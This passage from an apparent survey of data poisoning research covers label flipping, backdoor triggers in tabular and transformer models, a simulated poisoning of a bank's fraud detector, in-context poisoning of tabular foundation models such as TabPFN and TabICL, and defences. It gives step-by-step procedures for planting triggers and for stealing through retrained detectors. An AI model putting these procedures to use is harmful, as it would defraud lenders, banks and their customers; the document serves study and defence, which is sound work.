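Step 3 relies on the equations that any optimal SVM satisfies. They must still hold after the row moves slightly, so differentiating them gives linear equations for how the boundary changes. This works only while the same rows remain support vectors, so the attack moves the row in short steps. With a linear SVM, the damage can keep growing as the row moves away, so the attack also needs a limit on how extreme the row's values can be.

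Biggio and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images. Adding one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A single row would have much less influence in a table with thousands of rows, but the derivation does not depend on using image data.

It does not carry over to decision trees. If the lender uses a one-split tree, the best split lies between incomes of 30 and 50 no matter where above 50 the attacker places the false refusal. Moving that row from 80 to 120 does not change the tree, so there is again no slope to follow.

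### Flipping labels in a random forest

*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) uses a search instead of a gradient. The attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings, and can flip a fixed number of labels. Trying every combination is impractical, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten rows from 1,000. A greedy attack tries each flip separately, keeps the one that lowers accuracy most, and repeats. With 5,000 rows and 500 flips, this still requires training 2.5 million trees.

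Timber produces the same flips with less computation, because one flip rarely changes the whole tree. A tree chooses each split by counting the positive and negative rows on either side. For any given split, only the flipped row's side and original label matter, so there are four cases to check. Timber works these out in advance, follows the flipped row down to the first split that would change, and retrains only the part of the tree from that split down. A faster variant starts with the flips that require the least retraining and accepts the first one that lowers accuracy.

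The researchers attacked random forests of up to 15 trees on four public datasets. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. With 10% of the labels flipped, Timber lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.58 on wine data and from 0.92 to 0.70 on spam emails. On Musk2, a dataset of molecules, its fast variant lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.34 in 29 minutes, while the better of two attacks that don't use the model lowered it only to 0.49. Random flips had so little effect at these rates that the researchers left them out of the comparison.

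A budget of 10% gives an attacker far more power on some tables than on others. In the card data described earlier, where 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, an attacker who could change 0.2% of the labels could mark every fraud as legitimate.

In *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023) present another optimised attack, designed specifically for tables. They warn that flipped labels can make a skewed dataset look like an easy classification problem. The victim's own tests may add to this impression if the held-out rows come from the same poisoned table, because a model can score well on those rows by repeating their wrong labels.

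Poisoning appears to do less damage when results are averaged over many tables. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also tested XGBoost on 49 tables. The most harmful of three poisoning methods lowered XGBoost's mean score from 0.828 to 0.782, and the other two lowered it by less than 0.01.

### Random flips and the choice of model

In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) compared ten kinds of model on 8,054 malware samples from seven families. For the tree ensembles, the SVM and the multilayer perceptron, each row recorded how often a program used each type of processor instruction, with less weight on instructions that most programs share. The researchers randomly flipped 10% to 100% of each family's training labels, in steps of ten percentage points.

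The SVM began at about 96% accuracy and hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. Its accuracy fell slightly at 70% and then collapsed. The multilayer perceptron did slightly better throughout, and a standard gradient-boosting model was about as robust. The random forest started higher, at around 98%, but its accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of flipped labels rose to about 60%. XGBoost and LightGBM, two other boosted ensembles, were only slightly more robust than the forest.

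A model that learns the most common label in each region can still be right when 60% of the labels are wrong, if the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other six families. Each family then has the right label on 40% of its samples and each wrong label on only 10%. A fraud detector has only two labels, so wrong labels outnumber correct ones once random flips exceed 50%, and an attacker who chooses which rows to flip needs far fewer.

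The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere either. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, found the reverse ranking on images of handwritten digits. With 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by 7.05 percentage points for logistic regression, 4.95 for a linear SVM and 0.75 for a random forest. Image results are weak evidence about tables, but a reversal this clear suggests that the data and the model's settings matter as much as the type of model. For example, deep trees can memorise individual wrong labels, while averaging over many trees can cancel out some of the resulting errors.

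### How average accuracy hides harm to one row

In the malware data, the four smallest families together make up 253 samples, or 3% of the total. A model that misclassified every one of them could still be 97% accurate.

Harm to a single row is even harder to detect. Suppose a leaf of a lender's decision tree holds seven past applicants, four refused and three approved. Flipping one refusal to an approval changes the leaf's prediction from refusal to approval, so the applicant who arranged the flip gets the loan. If seven in 10,000 new applicants reach that leaf, overall accuracy changes by at most 0.07 percentage points, which no routine test would pick up.

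Attacks on one prediction can therefore require few changes to the training data and be hard to notice. In the tests described earlier, flipping a few dozen labels among 11,200 loans was often enough for linear classifiers. An attacker who can add rows might instead insert wrongly labelled copies of the target row.

### Frauds that enter the next training set

Fraudsters change their methods when a detector blocks them, so the data drift almost constantly, according to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021). Issuers respond by retraining on recent payments, some of which fraudsters made. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) identified retraining on data collected during use as a way for attackers to poison a model. Retraining can also give the newest rows disproportionate influence, as *Adversarial Learning in Real-World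 Fraud Detection* (2023) notes, so an attacker may need fewer poisoned rows.

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated such an attack with real transfers from an Italian bank and mostly artificial frauds. The bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks and gave recent transfers more weight. The attacker had malware on the devices of 30 customers and proceeded as follows:

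1. Study the victim's past transfers.
2. Draft a transfer whose time and amount fit the victim's habits.
3. Score it with a surrogate, an XGBoost model trained on older transfers. If the surrogate flags it, lower the amount and try again.
4. Submit the transfer. If the bank's detector flags it, the bank protects that victim. Otherwise the transfer enters the training data as legitimate.
5. Wait for the bank to retrain, then try to steal more.

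This attacker never changes a label. The bank itself attaches the wrong one, because it treats whatever its detector accepts as legitimate.

The table shows the average sum stolen over two months by an attacker who raises the amounts quickly, against detectors that the bank retrains every two weeks. The combined system pairs the random forest with an anomaly detector.

| Detector | Attacker knows nothing about it | Attacker knows everything |
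|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €65,107 | €347,093 |
| Combined system | €62,549 | €279,612 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €871,092 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | €468,046 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €488,120 |
| SVM | €349,876 | €1,029,231 |

The undetected frauds made up between one and about four in every 10,000 transactions, far less than the 10% in the Timber experiments. However, the attacker here wanted to rob 30 customers, not to lower the detector's overall accuracy.

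These sums combine the gains from evasion and poisoning. Every stolen transfer got past the detector, and some would have done so without retraining. The detector also uses features such as the number of recent transfers to the same account, so an undetected theft becomes part of the victim's history and can make the next theft look normal even to a model that never changes. Doubling the retraining frequency to once a week made no substantial difference in most cases, but it almost doubled the losses for the neural network when the attacker had full knowledge. The experiment shows that repeated fraud can be profitable, but it gives much weaker evidence of how much poisoning adds to the losses.

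The simulation also assumes that only the detector can stop a theft. In the worst case for the bank, the average victim loses over €34,000 in two months without complaining. A real customer who noticed the loss would alert the bank, which could then block the account and correct the labels.

Some systems retrain when they detect a change in the data rather than on a fixed schedule. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that poisoned rows can set off false alarms in such systems or stop them from adapting to a real change.

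### Who can write to the training data

Customers can add rows by using the service, but they have little control over the labels. They could not flip labels on the scale of the Timber experiments. In the Lending Club data described earlier, 10% of the labels is about 122,000 loans. A borrower who wants a loan recorded as repaid normally has to repay it, which can take years.

Outside suppliers have more power, because they can provide both the features and the labels. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) points out that malware-detection companies collect samples from online services whose labels often contain errors. A dishonest supplier could hide deliberate errors among the accidental ones. An employee who can edit the records could do the same, and would most closely resemble the attacker that Timber assumes.

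*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) distinguishes the number of rows an attacker can reach from the number they change. An employee who can pick the 50 most damaging labels in a whole table is more dangerous than a customer who can influence only 50 labels of their own. The paper reports that some models do worse than random guessing when the attacker flips up to 25% of the labels.

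Customers have limited influence over labels through disputes and fraud reports. A cardholder who falsely disputes a genuine payment may get it recorded as fraud. An accomplice who doesn't report a fraudulent payment leaves it recorded as legitimate. Both routes are plausible, but each false dispute risks an investigation, and an attacker would need many accounts to affect more than a few predictions. Delayed reporting is probably the bigger weakness because it requires no accomplice. If the issuer retrains the model before a victim reports a fraud, the model learns from the wrong label.

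### Filtering rows and checking where they came from

Data filters are meant to find poisoned rows before training. One method, reject on negative impact, removes rows that lower the model's accuracy. It would miss the flip in the seven-applicant leaf, because accuracy barely changes. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists this method alongside outlier detection and the use of small trusted datasets to guide training.

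An outlier filter would work better against the row that falsely records a refusal at an income of 120,000 euros. If the filter discards refused applicants who earn more than 70,000 euros, the attacker can raise the threshold only to 46,250 euros, and the applicant who earns 50,000 euros is still approved. But this filter stops only extreme rows. Paladini and colleagues tested two anomaly detectors against their bank attack and found no consistent benefit, because the frauds imitated each victim's normal transfers.

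Another filter corrects labels that differ from those of neighbouring rows. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proposed this kind of defence, and Calzavara and colleagues tested a version that looks at each row's 4, 8 or 12 nearest neighbours. If a large enough share of them have the same label, the row gets that label. They also tested bagging, which trains separate models on small subsets of the data and combines their predictions by vote, so each poisoned row affects only some of the votes. The table shows F1 scores when Timber flips 10% of the labels.

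| Dataset | Clean data | Poisoned, no defence | Neighbour relabelling | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Only the breast-cancer model recovered almost fully, and a single split already separates those classes well. The researchers chose the settings that gave the best validation scores, which favoured the defences. In fraud detection, relabelling could also do harm. A genuine fraud often has mostly legitimate payments around it, so the filter could relabel it as legitimate, the same change an attacker would make.

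Clean-label attacks use poisoned rows whose labels don't look suspicious. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for cleaning training data using verified examples, notes that these rows pass inspections that would expose a flipped label.

Paladini and colleagues had more success adding rows than removing them. They took legitimate transfers and changed details such as the recipient and the internet connection, but kept the amount and time. They labelled the altered transfers that the detector missed as fraud and added them to the training data. Against the fast-moving attacker who knew nothing about the detector, losses fell from €264,530 to zero for XGBoost and from €65,107 to €4,330 for the random forest, but only from €273,443 to €151,071 for the neural network. The defence needs a trustworthy dataset to start from. It also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, when at least 78% of each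 detector's alarms were already false.

Provenance checks cover where a row came from and who has changed it. Cinà and colleagues recommend letting only trusted people modify and validate training data, and keeping an audit trail of their changes. They also suggest collecting data at varied times and places, so that one attacker is less likely to supply much of it. These measures make it harder for an employee to flip labels secretly, and help the victim remove a bad supplier's rows after discovering them. They do little against a fraudster whose transfers arrive through the bank's normal channels with an accurate record of their origin.

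For those transfers, the bank could keep recent payments out of training until customers have had time to report fraud. This would remove many wrong labels, but the detector would take longer to learn new kinds of fraud.

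## Experiments with hidden triggers in training data

The poisoning attacks described so far cause errors on ordinary rows, so a victim who tests the right rows can find the errors. A backdoor causes errors only on rows that contain the trigger, and the victim does not know what the trigger is. In many experiments on tabular data, altering only 1% to 3% of the training rows gave the attacker nearly full control over the labels the model gave to triggered rows. However, most of these experiments put triggers in features that a real attacker could not set.

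### Planting a trigger step by step

Most of the attacks roughly follow the procedure of Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*. A borrower with an accomplice at a data supplier could use it against a lender as follows:

1. Train a few models on similar loans and rank the features by their influence on the predictions.
2. Choose between one and three features for the trigger.
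3. Choose a value for each, such as a loan for moving house, a term of 60 months and 11 open accounts.
4. Write these values into a small share of the training rows, say 100 of 10,000, and leave the other features alone.
5. Label those rows "repaid", the target label, whatever happened to the loans.
6. Once the lender has trained its model, submit a bad application with the same three values.

If no other rows contain this combination, it predicts "repaid" perfectly in the training data, and the model learns to rely on it.

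Researchers judge the result by the attack success rate on triggered rows and by accuracy on clean rows, which they compare with the accuracy of a model trained on clean data. The success rate needs the same comparison, because the trigger values may already be associated with the target label. Pleiter and colleagues found this on their particle-physics data, where one trigger made even a clean model predict the target class in most cases, so an attacker would not need a backdoor.

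Pleiter and colleagues assume that the attacker can write to the training data, because victims outsource training or use data from a compromised source. Their attacker knows the training data but not the model. They pay less attention to whether the attacker can later set the trigger features of a new row. Three of their four public datasets describe forest plots, particle collisions and objects in the night sky, where nobody has an obvious reason to cheat. The fourth covers loans, but the loan triggers they discuss involve the sub-grade, a risk rating that the lender assigns. The experiments therefore show how readily models learn triggers, but provide little evidence about who could use them.

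All of these attacks work through training, unlike those of Nassiri and colleagues, who place the trigger in a foundation model's context.

### Which features and values work

Pleiter and colleagues attacked three attention-based networks (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer), then XGBoost and another network, DeepFM. With 3% of the rows poisoned, a trigger in even the least effective single feature succeeded almost 100% of the time in all but one case. The choice of feature mattered only at lower poisoning rates, where a trigger in one feature could require at least 20 times as many poisoned rows as a trigger in another. Triggers using two or three features worked slightly better, but the benefit mostly disappeared above a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

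A feature's importance to the model did not reliably predict how well it worked as a trigger. More important features made better triggers on the physics data and on an artificial dataset, but on the loan data the less important ones often did better against two of the networks. Features with a tall, narrow distribution also made better triggers than evenly spread ones.

The way the researchers set the trigger value may explain this. They set out-of-range triggers above a feature's maximum by a tenth of its range, so for loans between 1,000 and 40,000 euros, the trigger is 43,900. In an evenly spread feature, such a value is only about two standard deviations above the mean. In a bell-shaped feature whose extremes lie five standard deviations from the mean, it is six above and stands out much more. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) reports a similar pattern for images, where triggers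 worked best along directions in which the data varied little. In the same test, success peaked at a moderate trigger strength and then declined, so a more extreme value is not always better.

A simple range check would catch a loan of 43,900 euros, so Pleiter and colleagues also tried in-range triggers, which set the three most important features to values that already occur in the table. Minimum values worked best, followed by maximum values, and nearly always succeeded with at most 0.4% of the rows poisoned. The most common values needed up to 3%. Extremes may be easier to learn because a model can separate them from all other values with one threshold, but needs two for a value in the middle. The researchers still preferred the most common values because these look least suspicious, and checked that no clean row contained all three.

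XGBoost was about as vulnerable as the networks. Most attacks on it reached 100% at very low poisoning rates, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

In the clean-label variant, the attacker skips step 5 and writes the trigger only into rows that already have the target label. With one out-of-range value as the trigger, this attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most experiments. The clean-label attack needs more rows because the other features already help to predict the label, so the model learns to rely less on the trigger. On the forest data, a successful attack on TabNet took 37 rows with false labels or about 121 with correct ones. The target class in that dataset had only 6,075 training rows, and the clean-label attack did not reach a high success rate against SAINT.

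### CatBack: one trigger for numbers and categories

Earlier triggers mostly used numerical features, because an attacker cannot follow a gradient from one category to another. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, solve this by giving each category a number based on how often it occurs. If a category occurs c times and the most common category in its column occurs c_max times, its number is

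r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1).

The most common category gets 0, and a category that occurs once gets 1. In the paper's example, categories A, B, C and D occur 50, 50, 30 and 20 times, which gives 0, 0, 0.408 and 0.612. A and B are tied, so B moves up to 0.01. The attacker keeps a lookup table to convert the numbers back into categories.

The trigger is a list of shifts, one per column, that the attacker adds to every row they poison. If the shift for the example column is 0.4, A and B both become C. Adding 0.4 to C's number exceeds the highest number, so C becomes D, while D stays the same. Triggered rows therefore don't all have the same values, which makes them harder to find.

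To calculate the shifts, the attacker trains a network on the converted table and selects rows outside the target class. The attacker then uses gradient descent to find shifts that raise the network's score for the target label, with penalties that keep the altered rows close to each column's most common value. The attacker applies the shifts to a few percent of the rows, gives those rows the target label and converts the numbers back into categories before releasing the table. The victim can then use any encoding for the categories.

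The table compares success rates on the two smallest datasets with 2% of the training rows poisoned. The random trigger sets some features to random values within their ranges, and the common-value trigger is the in-range method of Pleiter and colleagues.

| Dataset and trigger | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, CatBack | 99.6% | 93.4% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
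| Census income, random | 86.8% | 87.8% | 53.0% | 100.0% |
| Census income, common values | 15.2% | 17.5% | 2.0% | 18.6% |
| Bank marketing, CatBack | 99.9% | 100.0% | 88.2% | 97.3% |
| Bank marketing, random | 96.0% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 99.7% |
| Bank marketing, common values | 28.8% | 78.1% | 24.2% | 99.3% |

CatBack clearly beat the other attacks on the neural networks, but random values did slightly better against XGBoost. On the three larger datasets, every attack succeeded at least 93% of the time. The common-value trigger may have failed on the census data because many genuine rows probably contain the same combination of values, such as no capital gains and a 40-hour week. The model would learn from those rows not to link the combination with the target label.

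XGBoost has no gradients, so the attacker calculated the trigger for it on TabNet. The attack also transferred to Google's AutoML service, which gave no warning, and succeeded there 97% to 100% of the time. An attacker with only a tenth of the data still succeeded at least 99% of the time on the larger datasets, but only 52% to 83% on the bank data.

Some of the high success rates on card payments are weak evidence that the trigger can hide fraud. With "legitimate" as the target label and 1% of the rows poisoned, three of the models had success rates of 99.86% or 99.87%. These rates appear to cover all test payments, including the 99.83% that were already legitimate. A detector with no backdoor that caught four in five frauds would also label about 99.86% of payments legitimate, so the trigger may not have hidden any fraud. With "fraud" as the target, the trigger clearly worked, but an attack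 that blocks legitimate payments is of little use to most fraudsters.

CatBack keeps each feature within its range and each category valid, but does not enforce relations between columns. It also assumes that the attacker can later change the value in any column, including a person's race in the census data.

### Triggers made of ordinary values

Two earlier designs hide the trigger among patterns that occur naturally. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on security companies that train on files from public threat feeds. Anyone can submit a file, but antivirus engines supply the labels, so the attacker has to use a clean-label attack, placing the trigger in harmless programs.

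The researchers choose features with SHAP values, which estimate how far each feature pushes a prediction towards one label or the other. In their "independent" strategy, they pick the most influential features and choose a value for each one separately, favouring values that are rare or only weak evidence for either label. With a trigger of eight features out of 2,351 and 1% of the training files poisoned, the best version cut a boosted tree ensemble's detection of triggered malware from 100% to under 3%. But once the trigger combines three or four features, no genuine file has the same combination of values, which makes the poisoned files distinguishable from genuine ones.

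Their "combined" strategy builds the trigger from values that occur together:

1. Pick the feature that points most strongly to "harmless", and a value of it that is common in harmless files.
2. Discard every file without that value.
3. Repeat with the remaining files until the trigger is large enough.

The combined trigger can appear in hundreds or thousands of genuine files. This makes the poisoned files harder to find but weakens the attack, because the model also learns from the genuine files that contain the trigger. When the attacker could use only features that are editable in a working program, the tree ensemble still caught 83% of malware with the combined trigger, compared with 56% and 59% for two independent triggers.

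*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses blanks in health records as a trigger. Intensive-care staff leave many measurements unrecorded, and models that predict deaths often receive extra columns marking which values are missing. The trigger is a particular pattern of blanks across 17 variables and 48 hours. A network trained on genuine records generates the pattern, so it resembles normal gaps. With 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against a linear model. An earlier attack that altered the measurements needed 3% of the data poisoned. Somebody has to edit two days of a patient's record to use the trigger, which suggests an insider.

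Checking columns one at a time cannot reveal these triggers, because each value is normal. Searching for rare combinations of values doesn't help much either. A table with ten columns of ten categories each has 120,000 possible combinations of three values, so even a large clean table contains many rare ones. Tajalli and colleagues point out that there is no accepted measure of how noticeable a change to a row is, so a claim that a trigger is stealthy depends on which detectors the researchers tried.

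### When constraints or preprocessing break a trigger

A trigger works only if the same pattern reaches the model in training and at prediction. In the malware study, most features were hashed counts that an attacker cannot set directly, leaving 35 usable features. Removing those affected by more than one other feature left 17. The attack was weaker with this smaller set, but poisoning 2% of the files instead of 1% made up for much of the loss against the tree ensemble.

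Intruders control some features of network traffic, such as packet timing. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, put a timing trigger into stored traffic records that a detector reuses whenever it is trained on new attacks. The trigger succeeded 95% to 100% of the time. Overall accuracy fell from 99.95% but stayed above 97%, and an operator might notice the drop.

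Preprocessing can remove a trigger by accident. Joe and colleagues expect their attack to weaken if the developer leaves out the columns that mark missing values. A lender that recalculates the monthly instalment from the amount, rate and term would erase a trigger that depends on a false instalment. Capping extreme values is less reliable, because it would turn the loan of 43,900 euros into one of 40,000, and maximum values also make good triggers.

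Retraining has mixed effects on the CatBack attack. Tajalli and colleagues shifted a quarter of the columns in all the test rows and in a quarter of the training rows, then retrained the models. CatBack's success rate against TabNet fell to 19% on the census data and 24% on the forest data, but against SAINT it stayed above 91% on both.

### Filtering out poisoned rows

General outlier detectors perform poorly against CatBack. Isolation Forest, which flags rows that are easy to separate from the rest, found none of the 520 poisoned census rows. DBSCAN, which flags rows outside dense clusters, found 94 of them but also flagged more than half of the clean rows.

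The choice of features can greatly affect detection. On the malware data, Isolation Forest found about 1% of the poisoned files when it used every feature. With only the 32 most important features, it found all 6,000 files that carried an independent trigger, but it also discarded more than 11,000 harmless ones. It still found only 204 of the 6,000 files with the combined trigger.

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) builds a stronger filter on the same idea. The filter uses the most important features to cluster the rows labelled harmless, and assumes that the largest cluster is clean. It trains a model on that cluster and the malicious rows, adds the clusters that the model predicts best, and repeats. After adding 80% of the clusters, it discards the rest. The filter cut attack success rates from 51–88%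 to at most 6.5% on botnet traffic, and from 25–99% to 6–21% on malware.

Discarding clusters also removes unusual but genuine rows. The researchers tried to keep these rows by replacing the values of their most important features with values from clean rows. This worked fairly well on the traffic data, but on the malware data it sometimes made the attack more successful. They also warn that an attacker could mix irrelevant features into the trigger so that the poisoned rows no longer cluster together.

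Spectral Signatures, a defence from image research, uses a network's internal activations to find poisoned rows. It scores each row by how strongly its activations follow the main direction of variation across rows, then removes the rows with the highest scores. Pleiter and colleagues found that it separated poisoned from clean rows in most of their tests on TabNet. It mostly failed when the attacker built the trigger from the most common values in the target class, and CatBack evaded it in more than 75% of cases. A victim who outsources training and never sees the poisoned rows cannot use it.

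### Inspecting and repairing the model

Other defences examine the trained model. Neural Cleanse estimates, for each label, the smallest change that pushes rows into that label, and treats an unusually small change as a sign of a backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues report that it never detected CatBack, but four of their five datasets have only two labels, and the method cannot flag a backdoor when there are only two. It scores each label by how far the size of its change lies from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. Two values are always equally far from their median, so both scores are always 1/1.4826 = 0.6745, below the alarm threshold of 2. Nearly all the published scores for these datasets are about 0.67, with or without a backdoor.

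The tests of Beatrix, a defence that looks for unusual correlations between activations, seem to have the same flaw. Nearly all its scores on the two-label datasets are −0.3938, the logarithm of 0.6745. Only the forest data, which has seven classes, was a fair test of either method, and both missed the backdoor there.

Pleiter and colleagues instead tried every plausible value of each feature to see which ones forced a particular prediction. This could reveal a trigger in a single unimportant feature. Important features caused false alarms, because even a clean model predicted one forest type whenever the elevation was high enough.

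Fine-Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without identifying it. It deletes the neurons that are least active on clean rows, then briefly retrains the network on clean data. Against a one-feature trigger in FT-Transformer on the forest data, it cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 4.2% and clean accuracy from 95.4% to 92.1%. CatBack still succeeded 98.7% of the time on the same model and dataset, perhaps because its trigger can involve many features. Fine-Pruning removed most of CatBack's effect from FT-Transformer on the three smaller two-label datasets, but SAINT remained vulnerable on every dataset. A real defender also can't measure the success rate without knowing the trigger, and so can't tell when to stop pruning.

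*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective repair. The method calculates how much each feature contributes to each prediction and clusters the rows by these contributions. Rows with the same trigger tend to cluster because the trigger feature affects them in similar ways. If an analyst judges the pattern suspicious, the method deletes the connections that carry the trigger's influence into the network. The researchers tested it on network traffic with a trigger in the packets' time-to-live, a counter that the sender sets. They report that it removed the backdoor without harming detection of normal traffic. The defender needs data that contains the trigger, but in these tests 1% of the rows was enough.

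*Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) describes a way to remove the influence of chosen training rows from a boosted-tree model without retraining the whole model. Removing the poisoned rows this way cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to the level of a clean model, but the defender must first know which rows to remove.

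## Experiments on models that read labelled rows at prediction time

A flipped label or a hidden trigger normally has no effect until the victim next trains a model. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL instead read labelled rows from their context at every prediction, without retraining, so anyone who can write to the context may be able to change the next prediction. In experiments from 2026, one false row was often enough to reverse a chosen prediction. A conventional model, a random forest trained on the same rows, was even easier to mislead.

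### How a context produces a prediction

Developers train these models in advance, mostly on synthetic tables. They generate a random table, hide the labels of some rows, and adjust the network's weights until it predicts the hidden labels well from the remaining rows. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) used about 35 million such tables. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network predicts a new row's label in a single pass from the labelled rows supplied as context.

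Recent versions of both models follow the same steps:

1. Encode each value in relation to the other values in its column.
2. Combine the values in each row into one list of numbers, the row's embedding.
3. Update every embedding with information from the context rows, giving more weight to the rows that match it best.

The embeddings of the context rows include their labels, while the new row has no label yet. TabICL passes the new row's final embedding to a small neural network, which outputs the probabilities. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a different last step, a weighted vote over the context labels:

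p = Σ aₙyₙ, with aₙ = exp(sₙ) / Σ exp(sₘ).

Here yₙ is 1 if context row n has the label in question and 0 otherwise, and sₙ measures how well that row matches the new one. The model averages several such votes.

Suppose the context holds two refused applications, with match scores of 2 and 1, and one approved application, with a score of 0. Their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the new application has a 9% probability of approval. An attacker adds a copy of the new application with the label "approved", and it gets a match score of 3. The copy receives 64% of the weight, which raises the probability of approval to 68%. In the real model, a new row also changes the scores of the other rows, which can strengthen the attack.

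The context serves the same purpose as XGBoost's training data, so an attacker who can write to it does not need access to the model's weights or pretraining tables. How quickly a false row takes effect depends on how the operator manages the context. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) distinguishes a frozen context, which the operator fixes once and reuses, from a live one, which the model reads from a working table at each prediction. With a frozen context, the attacker has to insert the row before the operator fixes the context, as with ordinary training data. With a live context, the model reads the row at the next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards.

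Alparslan gives three examples of systems that can have live contexts: database functions that predict directly from a table, software agents that assemble a context on request, and retrieval systems that select the stored rows most similar to the new one. A retrieval system would certainly select an exact copy of the new row. Some systems have contexts that are only partly live. Prior Labs describes storing the processed context to speed up repeated predictions, and a false row added later would have no effect until the operator rebuilt that store.

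### One false copy of the target row

Alparslan tested the simplest targeted attack on a context. The attacker knows the feature values of the row they want misclassified, perhaps because it is their own loan application. They overwrite one to five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of that row, each with the wrong label. They need no knowledge of the model.

The experiment used 30 public datasets with two labels and only numerical features. Each context held at most 2,400 rows, and even five copies made up no more than 1.2% of it. Alparslan selected 1,480 target rows and counted an attack only if the model had predicted the row correctly beforehand. For comparison, he trained three conventional models on the same poisoned rows. The table shows the average share of attacked predictions that flipped.

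| Model | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 53% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Random forest | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 80% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 3% | 5% | 9% |

The wrong label caused these flips. When Alparslan inserted the same copies with the correct label, only one target row flipped across all datasets, models and numbers of copies. A single correctly labelled copy fixed 79% of TabICL's mistakes and 84% of TabPFN's. Predictions for other rows barely changed, and the area under the ROC curve on those rows moved by at most 0.001 on average. An operator who monitored only overall performance would therefore not notice the attack.

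The random forest's 98.7% flip rate with one copy follows almost directly from its default settings. Each tree trains on a random sample of the rows and keeps splitting until every leaf holds only one label. The target row always lands in the same leaf as its copy, so every tree that trained on the copy gives the wrong answer. Any given row appears in the samples of about 63% of the trees, which is enough to decide the vote. The 16 target rows that did not flip all had a genuine duplicate with the true label in the training data. A forest with larger leaves would probably be harder to flip.

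Logistic regression's prediction flipped only 1.8% of the time with one copy, because one row among hundreds or thousands barely changes the model's weights. But it predicted less well without an attack, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.885, compared with 0.958 for TabICL and 0.962 for TabPFN.

CatBoost and TabICL had nearly the same average flip rate with one copy, but they were vulnerable on different datasets. On a pulsar dataset, one copy flipped 59% of CatBoost's predictions and none of either foundation model's. On an electricity-price dataset, it flipped 10% of CatBoost's predictions, 50% of TabICL's and 87% of TabPFN's. An operator therefore can't use an average to judge how vulnerable a model is on a particular table. Alparslan also chose datasets on which both foundation models perform well, so the averages can't be used to rank types of model in general.

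Rows that already had a correctly labelled duplicate in the context were the best protected. Adding one mislabelled copy of such a row never flipped either foundation model's prediction for it. *TabPATE* (2026) uses this resistance in a privacy attack, which counts the mislabelled copies needed to flip a row's prediction to help infer whether the row is already in the context.

### How the copy changes the prediction

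In TabPFN, Alparslan could read the voting weights directly. Among the predictions that flipped with one copy, the copy received 31% of the weight on average, too little to flip the prediction alone. Genuine rows with the wrong label also gained weight, from 11% before the attack to 45%. Alparslan compares the copy to a catalyst because it increases the influence of other rows as well as adding its own vote. With three copies, the copies received 72% of the weight, and only 4% remained for the true label.

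TabICL has no such vote to inspect. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* found that a simple rule reproduces most of its predictions. The rule averages the embeddings of each class, then chooses the class whose average is nearest to the new row. One false copy barely moves the average of a class with hundreds of rows, so the attack should usually fail if TabICL followed only this rule.

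Alparslan found that the class averages barely moved, but the target row's embedding did. When the prediction flipped, one copy turned the embedding by roughly 39 degrees on average, and five copies by about 59 degrees, towards the average of the wrong class. Before the attack, about one of the target row's 25 nearest genuine neighbours had the wrong label. With one copy, that number rose to about 21 for rows whose predictions flipped and about seven for the rest.

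The nearest-average rule is an approximation, and about a quarter of the rows that flipped with one copy were still closer to their true class's average. Alparslan measured the weights and embeddings without altering them, so the results show patterns that accompany a flip but do not prove that those patterns cause it.

### Is the prediction a sound inference from forged evidence?

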